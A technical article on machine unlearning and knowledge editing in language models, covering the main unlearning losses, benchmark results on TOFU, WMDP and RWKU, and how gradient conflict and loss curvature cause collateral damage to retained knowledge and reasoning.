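# Gradient interference in shared weights and the targeted removal of knowledge from neural networks

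## Unlearning, editing and shared weights: the basics

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Ideally the model ends up as if it had never trained on that material. Knowledge editing, a related method, changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact. A neural network uses one set of weights for everything it does, so with either method, a change aimed at one fact can also affect other facts and general skills such as reasoning. The loss of knowledge or ability that the developers meant to keep is usually called collateral damage.

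### Weights, loss and gradient

The numbers in question are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. The probability of a whole text $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

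$$p(s;\theta)=\prod_{i} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1};\theta)$$

Training looks for weights that make the training texts probable. It minimises a loss, the average of $-\log p(s;\theta)$ over those texts. The loss is zero if the model predicts every token with certainty. It has no upper limit, because a text's loss goes to infinity as its probability goes to zero, and this matters when someone tries to increase the loss.

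The gradient $g$ of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Most unlearning methods keep this rule and swap in a different loss, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *GRU*.

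The training rule doesn't reserve particular weights for particular topics. In an ordinary dense network, a sentence about a novelist and a long-division problem pass through the same matrices and produce gradients over the same weights. The final weights are a compromise among all the training texts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting knowledge as spread across the parameters, with no identifiable unit that holds a given item. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or weights in a given model. Interference occurs when a weight update made for one objective changes performance on another. In unlearning, the change is usually for the worse, though it can be an improvement.

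### Why people want knowledge removed or replaced

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the standard reasons for unlearning. Models memorise personal details such as social security numbers, and European and Californian privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted. Models can also reproduce copyrighted books, and may help someone overcome an obstacle to making a biological weapon. Another reason is outdated information, which developers usually want to replace through knowledge editing rather than just remove. For example, when a country elects a new president, the model should name the new one.

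Editing and unlearning have different standards of success. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) observe that editing research aims to understand and manipulate models, while unlearning in their sense serves privacy. Suppose a model has learned someone's home address, and an engineer makes it answer with a different street. The edit has worked, but it counts as successful unlearning only if nobody can extract the old address.

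In principle, the clean way to unlearn part of the training data $D$, called the forget set $D_f$, is to train a new model from scratch on the rest, $D \setminus D_f$. The new model can't have learned anything from $D_f$ because it was never trained on it. For a large model, however, retraining at every request takes far too much compute. It also requires a complete list of the texts that carry the knowledge, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. Researchers therefore try to approximate the retrained model by training the existing one a little further. They use a forget set and a retain set $D_r$, which contains data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In practice the retain set is a small sample, sometimes just general text from Wikipedia, and it doesn't directly protect knowledge that it doesn't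 represent.

### The standard unlearning losses

Most methods minimise a sum of a loss for forgetting and a loss for retention:

$$L(\theta)=L_f(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

The retain loss $L_r$, weighted by $\lambda$, is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$ are the gradients of $L_f$ and $L_r$, and each update steps against their weighted sum. The two gradients are said to conflict when their inner product is negative, in which case a small step along $-g_f$ raises the retain loss.

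Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of $L_f$. It takes the training loss on the forget set and flips the sign:

$$L_{GA}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in D_f}\left[\log p(s;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. Minimising $L_{GA}$ makes the forget texts improbable, and $g_f$ is the negative of the ordinary training gradient on those texts. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent, which is meant to undo the original descent, instead starts a new trajectory and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

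Gradient ascent also has no stopping point, because $\log p$ has no lower limit. The gradient on a single token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is weak when $p$ is near 1 and strongest when $p$ is near 0, after the model has already stopped predicting the token. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which general performance drops quickly to zero and the model writes gibberish. Stopping early can avoid this, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

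Gradient difference adds the retain loss, so that the model climbs on the forget set and descends on the retain set:

$$L_{GD}(\theta)=L_{GA}(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

This helps, but the unbounded term remains. Wang and colleagues note that the forget term tends to dominate the updates, so performance on retained data can still fall sharply.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forget term itself. It derives from direct preference optimisation, a way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half. With $\theta_0$ for the weights before unlearning and $\beta>0$ for a sharpness setting, the loss is

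$$L_{NPO}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(s;\theta)}{p(s;\theta_0)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with a weight on each text,

$$w(s)=\frac{2\,p(s;\theta)^{\beta}}{p(s;\theta)^{\beta}+p(s;\theta_0)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $w=1$. With $\beta=1$, a text whose probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value gets $w=0.2$, so the push fades out as forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model under conditions that include nearly orthogonal inputs, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. This result concerns only how fast the weights move. NPO still moves away from the original model, and its loss does not identify which directions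 are safe.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a variant called SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails*. It drops the comparison with the old model and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. They object that NPO's $w$ is close to 1 for every text at first, so early training is effectively gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations and ignores its output probabilities. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activation vector that a chosen layer produces for text $x$, averaged over its tokens. In the form that Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) give in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the loss is

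$$L_{RMU}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, $c$ sets the length of the target vector and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. The first term drags the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second holds the activations for ordinary text where they were. Later layers then receive something close to noise, and Dang and colleagues argue that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token and produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found a practical limit. In middle and late layers the activations can be longer than $c$, and then the forget loss fails to converge, so they scale $c$ to the activations. RMU remains a common point of comparison, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary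 for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

### Measuring forgetting and retention

An unlearning experiment has to show that the model has lost the targeted knowledge and kept its other knowledge. Both tests are needed because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question passes the first but is useless. A stricter test compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set (the data to be forgotten), but no such model is available for real pretraining data.

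TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, avoids this problem by using fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 such authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts exist nowhere else, fine-tuning a second copy on only the remaining authors produces a true reference model with little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

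Its forgetting score uses a truth ratio, which for each question is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model. The p-value is called "forget quality", and above 0.05 the test finds no significant difference between the two models. The retention score, "model utility", is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so it is close to zero if any one of them is.

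Fan and colleagues tested the main methods by having Llama-2-7B-chat forget 5% of the authors. NPO and SimNPO also had a retain loss. The last column measures how much of the correct wording the model still produces for the authors it should remember.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Recall on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained without the data | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
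| Gradient ascent | below 0.00000001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.00000001 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO scores almost the same as the retrained model on the two headline measures, but the last column shows that its recall of the authors it was supposed to keep has fallen by nearly half. Model utility barely reflects this loss, and a high p-value only means that one test on one statistic found no difference. These results are compatible with Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods they reviewed is equivalent to retraining.

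The second benchmark, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge. Its first version, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 4,157 questions on topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to weapons work. After unlearning, a model should do badly on these questions but keep its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Both tests offer four options, so guessing scores about 25%. An early version of RMU, called CUT, lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, and only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. But accuracy fell steeply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are the closest to the forget set and too small a share of the exam to move the average much.

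A score near 25% is hard to interpret without the retention score. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that began at 64.4% on WMDP biology and 59.8% on MMLU, and both scores fell to 24.7%. The WMDP score alone would suggest perfect forgetting, but the model had lost the ability to take either test. NPO with a retain loss scored 30.5% on the biology questions and 38.2% on MMLU, so a bounded loss did not prevent heavy damage. RMU scored 28.0% and 50.1%, a much larger MMLU loss than Li and colleagues reported for CUT. Results for nominally the same family of methods depend a good deal on version and settings.

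RWKU uses 200 real celebrities as targets and supplies no forget set or retain set. Its neighbour set contains facts close to the target that the model should keep. After forgetting Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues tested Llama-3-Instruct with 8 billion parameters, scoring answers by their overlap with the correct wording. Applying NPO to all the weights lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 26.2, but it also lowered the neighbour score from 90.7 to 72.6. MMLU, a general exam, barely reflected this loss of nearby knowledge, falling only from 65.7% to 64.8%.

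How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on how it is asked. When Jin and colleagues trained the model to reply that it didn't know, it mostly learnt to decline questions rather than to forget the answers. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

MMLU is also a poor measure of reasoning, because most of it tests recall and a model can answer without writing out its steps. RWKU scores reasoning separately on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard problems that the model works through in writing. One method in the comparison, representation engineering, steers the activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. It left the MMLU score at 64.8% but cut the reasoning score from 42.3% to 26.3%. The weight-changing methods mostly kept their reasoning scores, so this result isn't evidence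 that unlearning generally harms reasoning. But it shows that reasoning can fall much further than MMLU, so a paper that reports only MMLU can't establish whether a method preserved reasoning.

CounterFact is a standard test for knowledge editing. Each item requires editing a model to make a false statement about a real subject, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model wouldn't make this statement before the edit, so any success must come from the edit. The test then checks whether the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and whether it keeps its old answers about similar subjects, such as other Paris landmarks.

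## How a weight update for one objective changes performance on another

Gradients can be used to estimate the collateral damage from a weight update before it is made, whereas benchmarks measure the damage afterward. The same calculation also shows where the damage comes from.

### The first-order effect

An unlearning step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_f$. If the step is small enough, the retain loss behaves like a straight line along it:

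$$L_r(\theta-\eta g_f)-L_r(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

The inner product $g_f\cdot g_r$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the forgetting step lowers the retain loss. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the retain loss. This can happen even when both gradients are nonzero at every weight, because increases in the loss through some weights cancel decreases through others. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the retain loss rises. For example, with $\eta=0.01$ and an inner product of $-5$, it rises by about 0.05.

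Because the formula is symmetric, a step of the same size on the retain loss changes the forget loss by the same amount, $-\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r$. When the gradients conflict, a step on either loss therefore undoes part of the progress on the other. Patel and Qiu (2025) point out in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* that training on the retain loss may then restore what training on the forget loss has just removed.

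Most methods step against the weighted sum $g_f+\lambda g_r$, which adds a protective term:

$$\Delta L_r\approx-\eta\left(g_f\cdot g_r+\lambda\|g_r\|^2\right)$$

The retain loss now rises only if the conflict outweighs the second term, which depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of $-0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the forget gradient has to be more than ten times as long as the retain gradient to raise the retain loss. Gradient ascent can easily produce this difference, because the forget gradient grows as forgetting proceeds, while a well-trained model starts with a small retain gradient.

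The conflict arises because gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training gradient. Let $h$ be the ordinary training gradient on the forget text. During training, a step on that text changed the loss on the retain texts by about $-\eta\,h\cdot g_r$. This often lowered the loss, since any English sentence gives some practice in grammar and common vocabulary. Gradient ascent uses $g_f=-h$, so the same overlap now raises the retain loss by about $\eta\,h\cdot g_r$. Removing a text therefore does more harm to performance on the texts it most helped the model learn. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, make the same point, warning that a model forgetting a text may also have to unlearn the grammar in it.

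Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out how much of this damage is unavoidable. They fix the amount $Q$ by which the loss on the forget text has to rise in one step and the distance $R$ that the weights may move, then find the step that does least harm to retained data. For gradients of fixed length, the minimum harm never falls as $h\cdot g_r$ increases. To first order, some rise in the retain loss is unavoidable exactly when

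$$\cos(h,g_r)>\sqrt{1-q^2},\qquad q=\frac{Q}{R\,\|h\|}$$

Here $q$ is the required rise as a fraction of the largest rise that a step of length $R$ could produce. Damage becomes unavoidable when the cosine exceeds 0.995 for $q = 0.1$, or about 0.44 for $q = 0.9$. Requiring only a small rise at each step therefore leaves much freedom in choosing a direction, which plain gradient ascent doesn't use. This freedom disappears when the forget and retain sets are identical, since the cosine is then 1. The result covers a single step, and Chen and colleagues note that the same forget set can become harder to remove after several steps.

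### Input overlap and error overlap

For a single linear layer, the inner product has a simple form. The layer has a weight matrix $W$ and turns an input vector $a$ into the output $Wa$. Let $\delta$ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. It gives the rate at which the loss would change if each output entry changed. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, a matrix whose entry in row $m$ and column $n$ is $\delta_m a_n$. For two examples $i$ and $j$, multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives

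$$\sum_{m,n}\delta_{i,m}\,a_{i,n}\,\delta_{j,m}\,a_{j,n}=(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)\,(a_i\cdot a_j)$$

Within a layer, the inner product of two gradients is the inner product of their error signals times the inner product of their inputs. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this identity can be used to compute gradient inner products without storing the gradients, with the results summed over all layers. In a language model, every token has its own input and error signal at each layer, so the sum also runs over pairs of tokens.

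If either factor is zero, the layer contributes no first-order interference, but the two cases don't give equal protection. A training step on example $i$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta_i a_i^{\top}$, which changes the layer's output for example $j$ by

$$-\eta\,\delta_i\,(a_i\cdot a_j)$$

With orthogonal inputs, a step of any size leaves the output for $j$ unchanged. With orthogonal error signals, the output for $j$ does change, and although $j$'s loss is flat in that direction at first, a longer step can raise it. In a deep network, even orthogonal inputs don't give full protection, because changes to earlier layers alter the inputs that later layers receive. Exact orthogonality is also rare, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap slightly.

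The error signal also shrinks as a prediction improves. When the model predicts a retained fact perfectly, $\delta_j$ is zero, and so is the fact's gradient. The first-order formula then predicts no damage from any update, even one that destroys the fact. Describing that damage requires the second-order term of the expansion.

### Curvature and the first step away from a minimum

For a weight change $\Delta$, the second-order approximation is

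$$L_r(\theta+\Delta)-L_r(\theta)\approx g_r\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H_r\,\Delta$$

The Hessian $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, and $\Delta^{\top}H_r\Delta$ is the curvature along $\Delta$ times the square of the step's length. Doubling the step doubles the first term and quadruples the second. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this expansion for classifiers with a convex loss, whose curvature is never negative. A language model's loss isn't convex, but Bu and colleagues found positive curvature along the update at most steps of their experiments. When they unlearned part of TOFU from Phi-1.5, a small language model, a quadratic curve fitted the losses well at most steps.

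Positive curvature limits even a step in a good direction. Suppose that an update direction $v$ agrees with the retain gradient, so that $g_r\cdot v>0$. The step $-\eta v$ lowers the retain loss only while

$$\eta<\frac{2\,g_r\cdot v}{v^{\top}H_r\,v}$$

Beyond this point, the quadratic term dominates. Bu and colleagues use the condition to set the learning rate, which they and others have found hard to choose by hand in unlearning.

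Curvature matters most at the point where unlearning normally begins, the end of training. Suppose that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss on all its data, and that the forget set makes up a fraction $\rho$ of that data. The total gradient is zero there:

$$\rho\,h+(1-\rho)\,g_r=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad g_r=-\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,h$$

The two training gradients now point in opposite directions. The model has already learned everything on which the two sets agree, and only their disagreement is left. A first ascent step $\Delta=\eta h$ therefore does no harm to first order. It even lowers the retain loss slightly:

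$$\Delta L_r\approx-\eta\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\|h\|^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,h^{\top}H_r\,h$$

For a forget set of 1%, the factor in the first term is only 1/99, so with positive curvature the second term soon outweighs the first. The first step also changes the retain gradient to about $g_r+\eta H_r h$, and the added part, $\eta H_r h$, conflicts with further ascent. Unlearning can therefore create a gradient conflict within a few steps, even if there was none at the start.

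Language models only approximate this situation. Developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the retain set is a small sample whose gradient can differ from that of all the remaining data. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which alone can upset the cancellation. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) exactly solved a case with such a penalty. They studied logistic regression, using an exponential loss to make the algebra tractable, and compared retraining to a combination of ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set.

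As an example of their formula, suppose 900 examples are retained and 100 forgotten, and one feature occurs in 180 of the retained examples and 10 of the forgotten ones, always indicating the correct label. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training on everything gives this feature a weight of 0.829. Retraining without the forget set raises the weight to 0.853, because the feature is more common in the retained data than in the full set. Combined ascent and descent lowers it to 0.567. The ascent term reduces the weight because the feature also occurs in the forgotten examples, even though the retained data support it more strongly. For this weight, the original model is closer to the retrained model than the unlearned model is.

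Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested the two ascent methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either hardly changed the model or broke it. On one forget set, some runs of ascent plus descent improved forgetting without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter as much computation as full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

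### A worked example with two facts

A model with two weights and one output is enough to show how the pieces fit together. Its output is $w\cdot x$, its weights are $w=(1,\,0.5)$, and it stores two facts:

- Fact A has the input $x_A=(1,\,0)$ and the output 1.
- Fact B has the input $x_B=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the output $0.6+0.4=1$.

Both outputs are correct. To remove fact A, an engineer wants its output to be 0. The smallest weight change that does this is $\Delta=(-1,\,0)$, which gives the weights $(0,\,0.5)$. This change also lowers fact B's output from 1 to 0.4. With the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(\text{output}-1)^2$, B's loss rises from 0 to $\tfrac12(0.6)^2=0.18$.

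The first-order formula predicts none of this damage, because B's error starts at zero and so does its gradient. The damage comes entirely from curvature. For this loss $H_r=x_Bx_B^{\top}$, so the second-order term is $\tfrac12(x_B\cdot\Delta)^2=0.18$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. Both inputs have length 1. For any two such facts with input overlap $c$, plain removal raises the loss on the retained fact by $c^2/2$, so an overlap of 0.1 would raise it by only 0.005.

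Gradient descent reaches the same end point gradually, and the conflict develops along the way. If the forget loss is half the square of A's output, then $g_f=(1,\,0)$ at the start. A step with $\eta=0.1$ lowers A's output to 0.9 and B's to 0.94. Fact B now has an error of $-0.06$, so its gradient is $(-0.036,\,-0.048)$. The forget gradient is now $(0.9,\,0)$, and its inner product with B's gradient is $-0.0324$. The cosine between them is $-0.6$, but it was undefined while B's gradient was zero, so measuring the gradients only once, before unlearning, would not have revealed the conflict.

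### Origins in continual and multi-task learning

Researchers studied gradient conflict long before they applied it to unlearning. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns new material loses what it learned earlier. This became the central problem of continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another. In 2017, David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which uses the inner product between gradients as a constraint. GEM keeps some examples from past tasks and adjusts each update so that, to first order, the loss on those examples doesn't rise.

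*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018) defines transfer and interference by the sign of the inner product between two examples' training gradients. If it is positive, learning one example improves performance on the other. If it is negative, learning one makes the model forget the other. The paper links both effects to shared weights, since two examples that use separate weights can neither interfere with nor help each other. The transfer that makes training efficient becomes a source of damage in unlearning, because an update that worsens performance on one example can also worsen it on the examples that benefited from learning it.

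In multi-task learning, a model trains on several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called two task gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, and proposed PCGrad, which removes the conflicting component. They argue that conflict is harmful when combined with high curvature and a large difference in gradient length. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the dominant task improves less than the gradients predict and the other task worsens more than they predict. They argue that conflict alone isn't harmful, since a small step along the average gradient still lowers the average loss.

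Gradient ascent on a well-trained model can produce the same combination when the forget gradient grows and the retain gradient is small near a curved minimum of the retain loss. But the standard of harm is stricter in unlearning. A developer of a multi-task model may accept worse performance on one task for a larger gain on another, whereas unlearning should avoid raising the retain loss.

### Measurements during unlearning

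In *GRU*, Wang and colleagues tracked the cosine between the forget and retain gradients while a model forgot 5% of the TOFU authors. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the cosine dropped sharply and the retain loss rose. When they used GRU, which removes the conflicting part of the forget gradient at each step, both stayed steady. This comparison is better evidence that conflict causes damage than the correlation alone, but GRU also limits the length of each update, which could account for part of the improvement.

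Other groups report similar patterns. Xiao and colleagues found a negative average cosine for every method they compared on WMDP. Patel and Qiu tracked the cosine while training image classifiers to forget randomly chosen images, and found lower values under the conventional sum of losses than under their own method, which rewards agreement between the gradients. *KUDA* (2026) reports a marked conflict between the gradients for RMU and angles close to 90° for its own method, although curvature can cause damage even at 90°.

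When comparing such results, it matters which loss the forget gradient comes from, because this determines what the cosine's sign means. *AIM* (2026) reports a cosine of about $-0.12$ between forget and retain gradients at the first step of unlearning in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, and treats this as a conflict. That is correct if the forget gradient comes from the loss minimised to forget. If it is the ordinary training gradient, an ascent step along it would lower the retain loss, as at an exact minimum of the combined training loss.

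A cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients, which help determine how much damage a step does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, therefore use the inner product itself, under the name G-effect. They calculate two scores at each step:

$$e_u=h\cdot g_f,\qquad e_r=g_r\cdot g_f$$

A strongly negative $e_u$ means that the step removes the forget text, and a negative $e_r$ means that it also harms retained data. A good objective would have a very negative $e_u$ and an $e_r$ of zero or above.

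They applied the scores to Llama-2-7B as it forgot 5% of the TOFU authors over about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, $e_u$ fell from near zero to about $-350{,}000$, and $e_r$ followed a similar course on a similar scale. Since $g_f=-h$ here, $e_u$ is minus the squared length of the gradient, so that length must have reached roughly 590. Most of the damage happened between steps 20 and 40. The scores later returned towards zero, but this didn't mean the model had recovered, because the effects of the steps add up. Layers 1 to 11 had much larger scores than the middle and deep layers. The researchers conclude that unlearning distorts general knowledge in the early layers, though the scores only show where the predicted change in loss arises, not what kind of knowledge is involved.

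NPO produced much smaller scores. Its weight $w(s)$ scales each text's interference without changing the sign. Wang and colleagues found that the weight tends to be larger for texts whose unlearning does little harm to retained data, with some clear exceptions. They also tested a weighted form of gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by a power of the token's current probability. This weakens the update from tokens the model has already stopped predicting. With this weighting, the harm to retained data was much smaller than the effect on the forget set.

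The scores agreed fairly well with the unlearning results. The table below gives extraction strength, which is higher when the model can reproduce the rest of an answer from a shorter portion given as a prompt. All three methods also penalized changes to the model's predictions on retained data.

| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 |
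| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Even the best of these lost more than two-fifths of the extraction strength on retained authors. Without the penalty, every objective examined had a negative $e_r$ overall.

The G-effect has limits that follow from its derivation. It assumes small weight changes, which is why the researchers recalculate it at each step, and it leaves out the Hessian. The optimiser is another source of error. The formula $-\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r$ assumes that the weights move exactly against the gradient, but both Wang teams trained with AdamW, a version of the common optimiser Adam. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $v$, separately for each weight. The first-order change is then

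$$-\eta\,g_r\cdot\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Ding and colleagues measured how much this matters for estimating the contribution of individual training examples. Under Adam, estimates from plain gradient products had a correlation of only 0.11 with the true contributions in one comparison and 0.74 in another, while estimates that took Adam's scaling into account exceeded 0.99. Cosines between raw gradients may therefore give a poor forecast of the actual damage when Adam does the updating.

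Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, compared gradient products with measured damage in a controlled experiment. They trained a model on TOFU but withheld some facts about 20 of the authors it describes. They ran gradient ascent on two forget sets. The first contained five memorised facts about each of these authors, and the second also contained five facts the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

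| Questions | Before | Memorised facts only | With never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Other memorised facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Facts about real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

With the first forget set, performance on other facts about the target authors declined about as much as performance on facts about unrelated authors. The gradients for those other facts also overlapped with the forget gradient barely more than the gradients for the unrelated facts did.

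Including facts the model had never learned in the deletion request barely increased forgetting of the memorised ones, but it greatly increased the damage to retained knowledge. Measured by inner product, the retain gradient also overlapped far more with the gradient of the never-learned facts than with that of the memorised ones. Kim and colleagues explain that the never-learned facts have no memorised target, so their gradients overlap broadly with those of retained knowledge. Gradient length probably contributes as well, since the error signal for a memorised answer is tiny at first, while for a never-learned one it is large from the first step.

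## What factual recall and reasoning share in the weights

After an engineer erases a fact, a model can fail at a reasoning problem for two reasons. It may lack a premise. For example, if it no longer knows which country Kigali is in, it can't work out which currency a visitor needs. Or the update may have damaged the weights that carry out the inference, in which case the model also fails when the prompt supplies every premise. Only damaged inference is evidence that recall and reasoning share weights. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the model's performance on closed-book questions, which it has to answer from memory, and open-book questions, which come with a text containing the answer.

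Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They sorted the components of a model's weight matrices by loss curvature, removed those with the lowest curvature rather than targeting a list of facts, and measured which abilities suffered.

### Curvature averaged over many inputs

The full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. Even for a single weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, it would have about $2\times10^{15}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues instead used Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. For the same weight matrix, K-FAC needs only two smaller matrices with about 138 million entries in total.

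The method relies on the form of a layer's gradient, which for one token is $\delta a^{\top}$, with $a$ the input and $\delta$ the error signal. Take a unit vector $u$ in the output space and a unit vector $v$ in the input space. The matrix $uv^{\top}$ is then a direction in which the weights can move, and the loss changes along it at the rate

$$(u\cdot\delta)\,(v\cdot a)$$

If the target tokens come from the model's own predictions, the average square of this rate equals the average curvature in that direction. K-FAC also treats the two factors as independent, so that the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

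$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot\delta)^2(v\cdot a)^2\right]\approx(u^{\top}G\,u)\,(v^{\top}A\,v),\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}],\quad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$$

Merullo and colleagues estimated $G$ and $A$ from about 20 million tokens of text. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ one of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then the direction $u_iv_j^{\top}$ has curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They could therefore rank all such directions in the matrix by curvature without computing the Hessian.

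Averaging over many texts reverses the usual link between curvature and memorisation. Earlier studies looked at single training examples and found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change in the weights destroys exact recall. But each memorised passage has its own sharp directions, which other text hardly uses. Suppose the curvature along one direction is 1 for each of a million passages, while along another it is 10,000 for a single memorised passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature is then 1 along the first direction and only 0.01 along the second. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts those that many inputs use near the top and those that serve single items near the bottom.

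Activations in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, fit this account. At the input to one feed-forward block, in layer 22, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

### Removing the low-curvature components

The edit first writes a weight matrix as a sum over the ranked directions:

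$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}W\,v_j$$

The method keeps the terms with the largest $\lambda_i\mu_j$ until the kept products add up to 60% of the total over all terms, and sets every other $C_{ij}$ to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. The second-order formula predicts a small rise in average loss, because the loss is nearly flat along the deleted directions on average. On held-out text, the average loss rose by about 0.18 (perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, went from 19.0 to 22.8).

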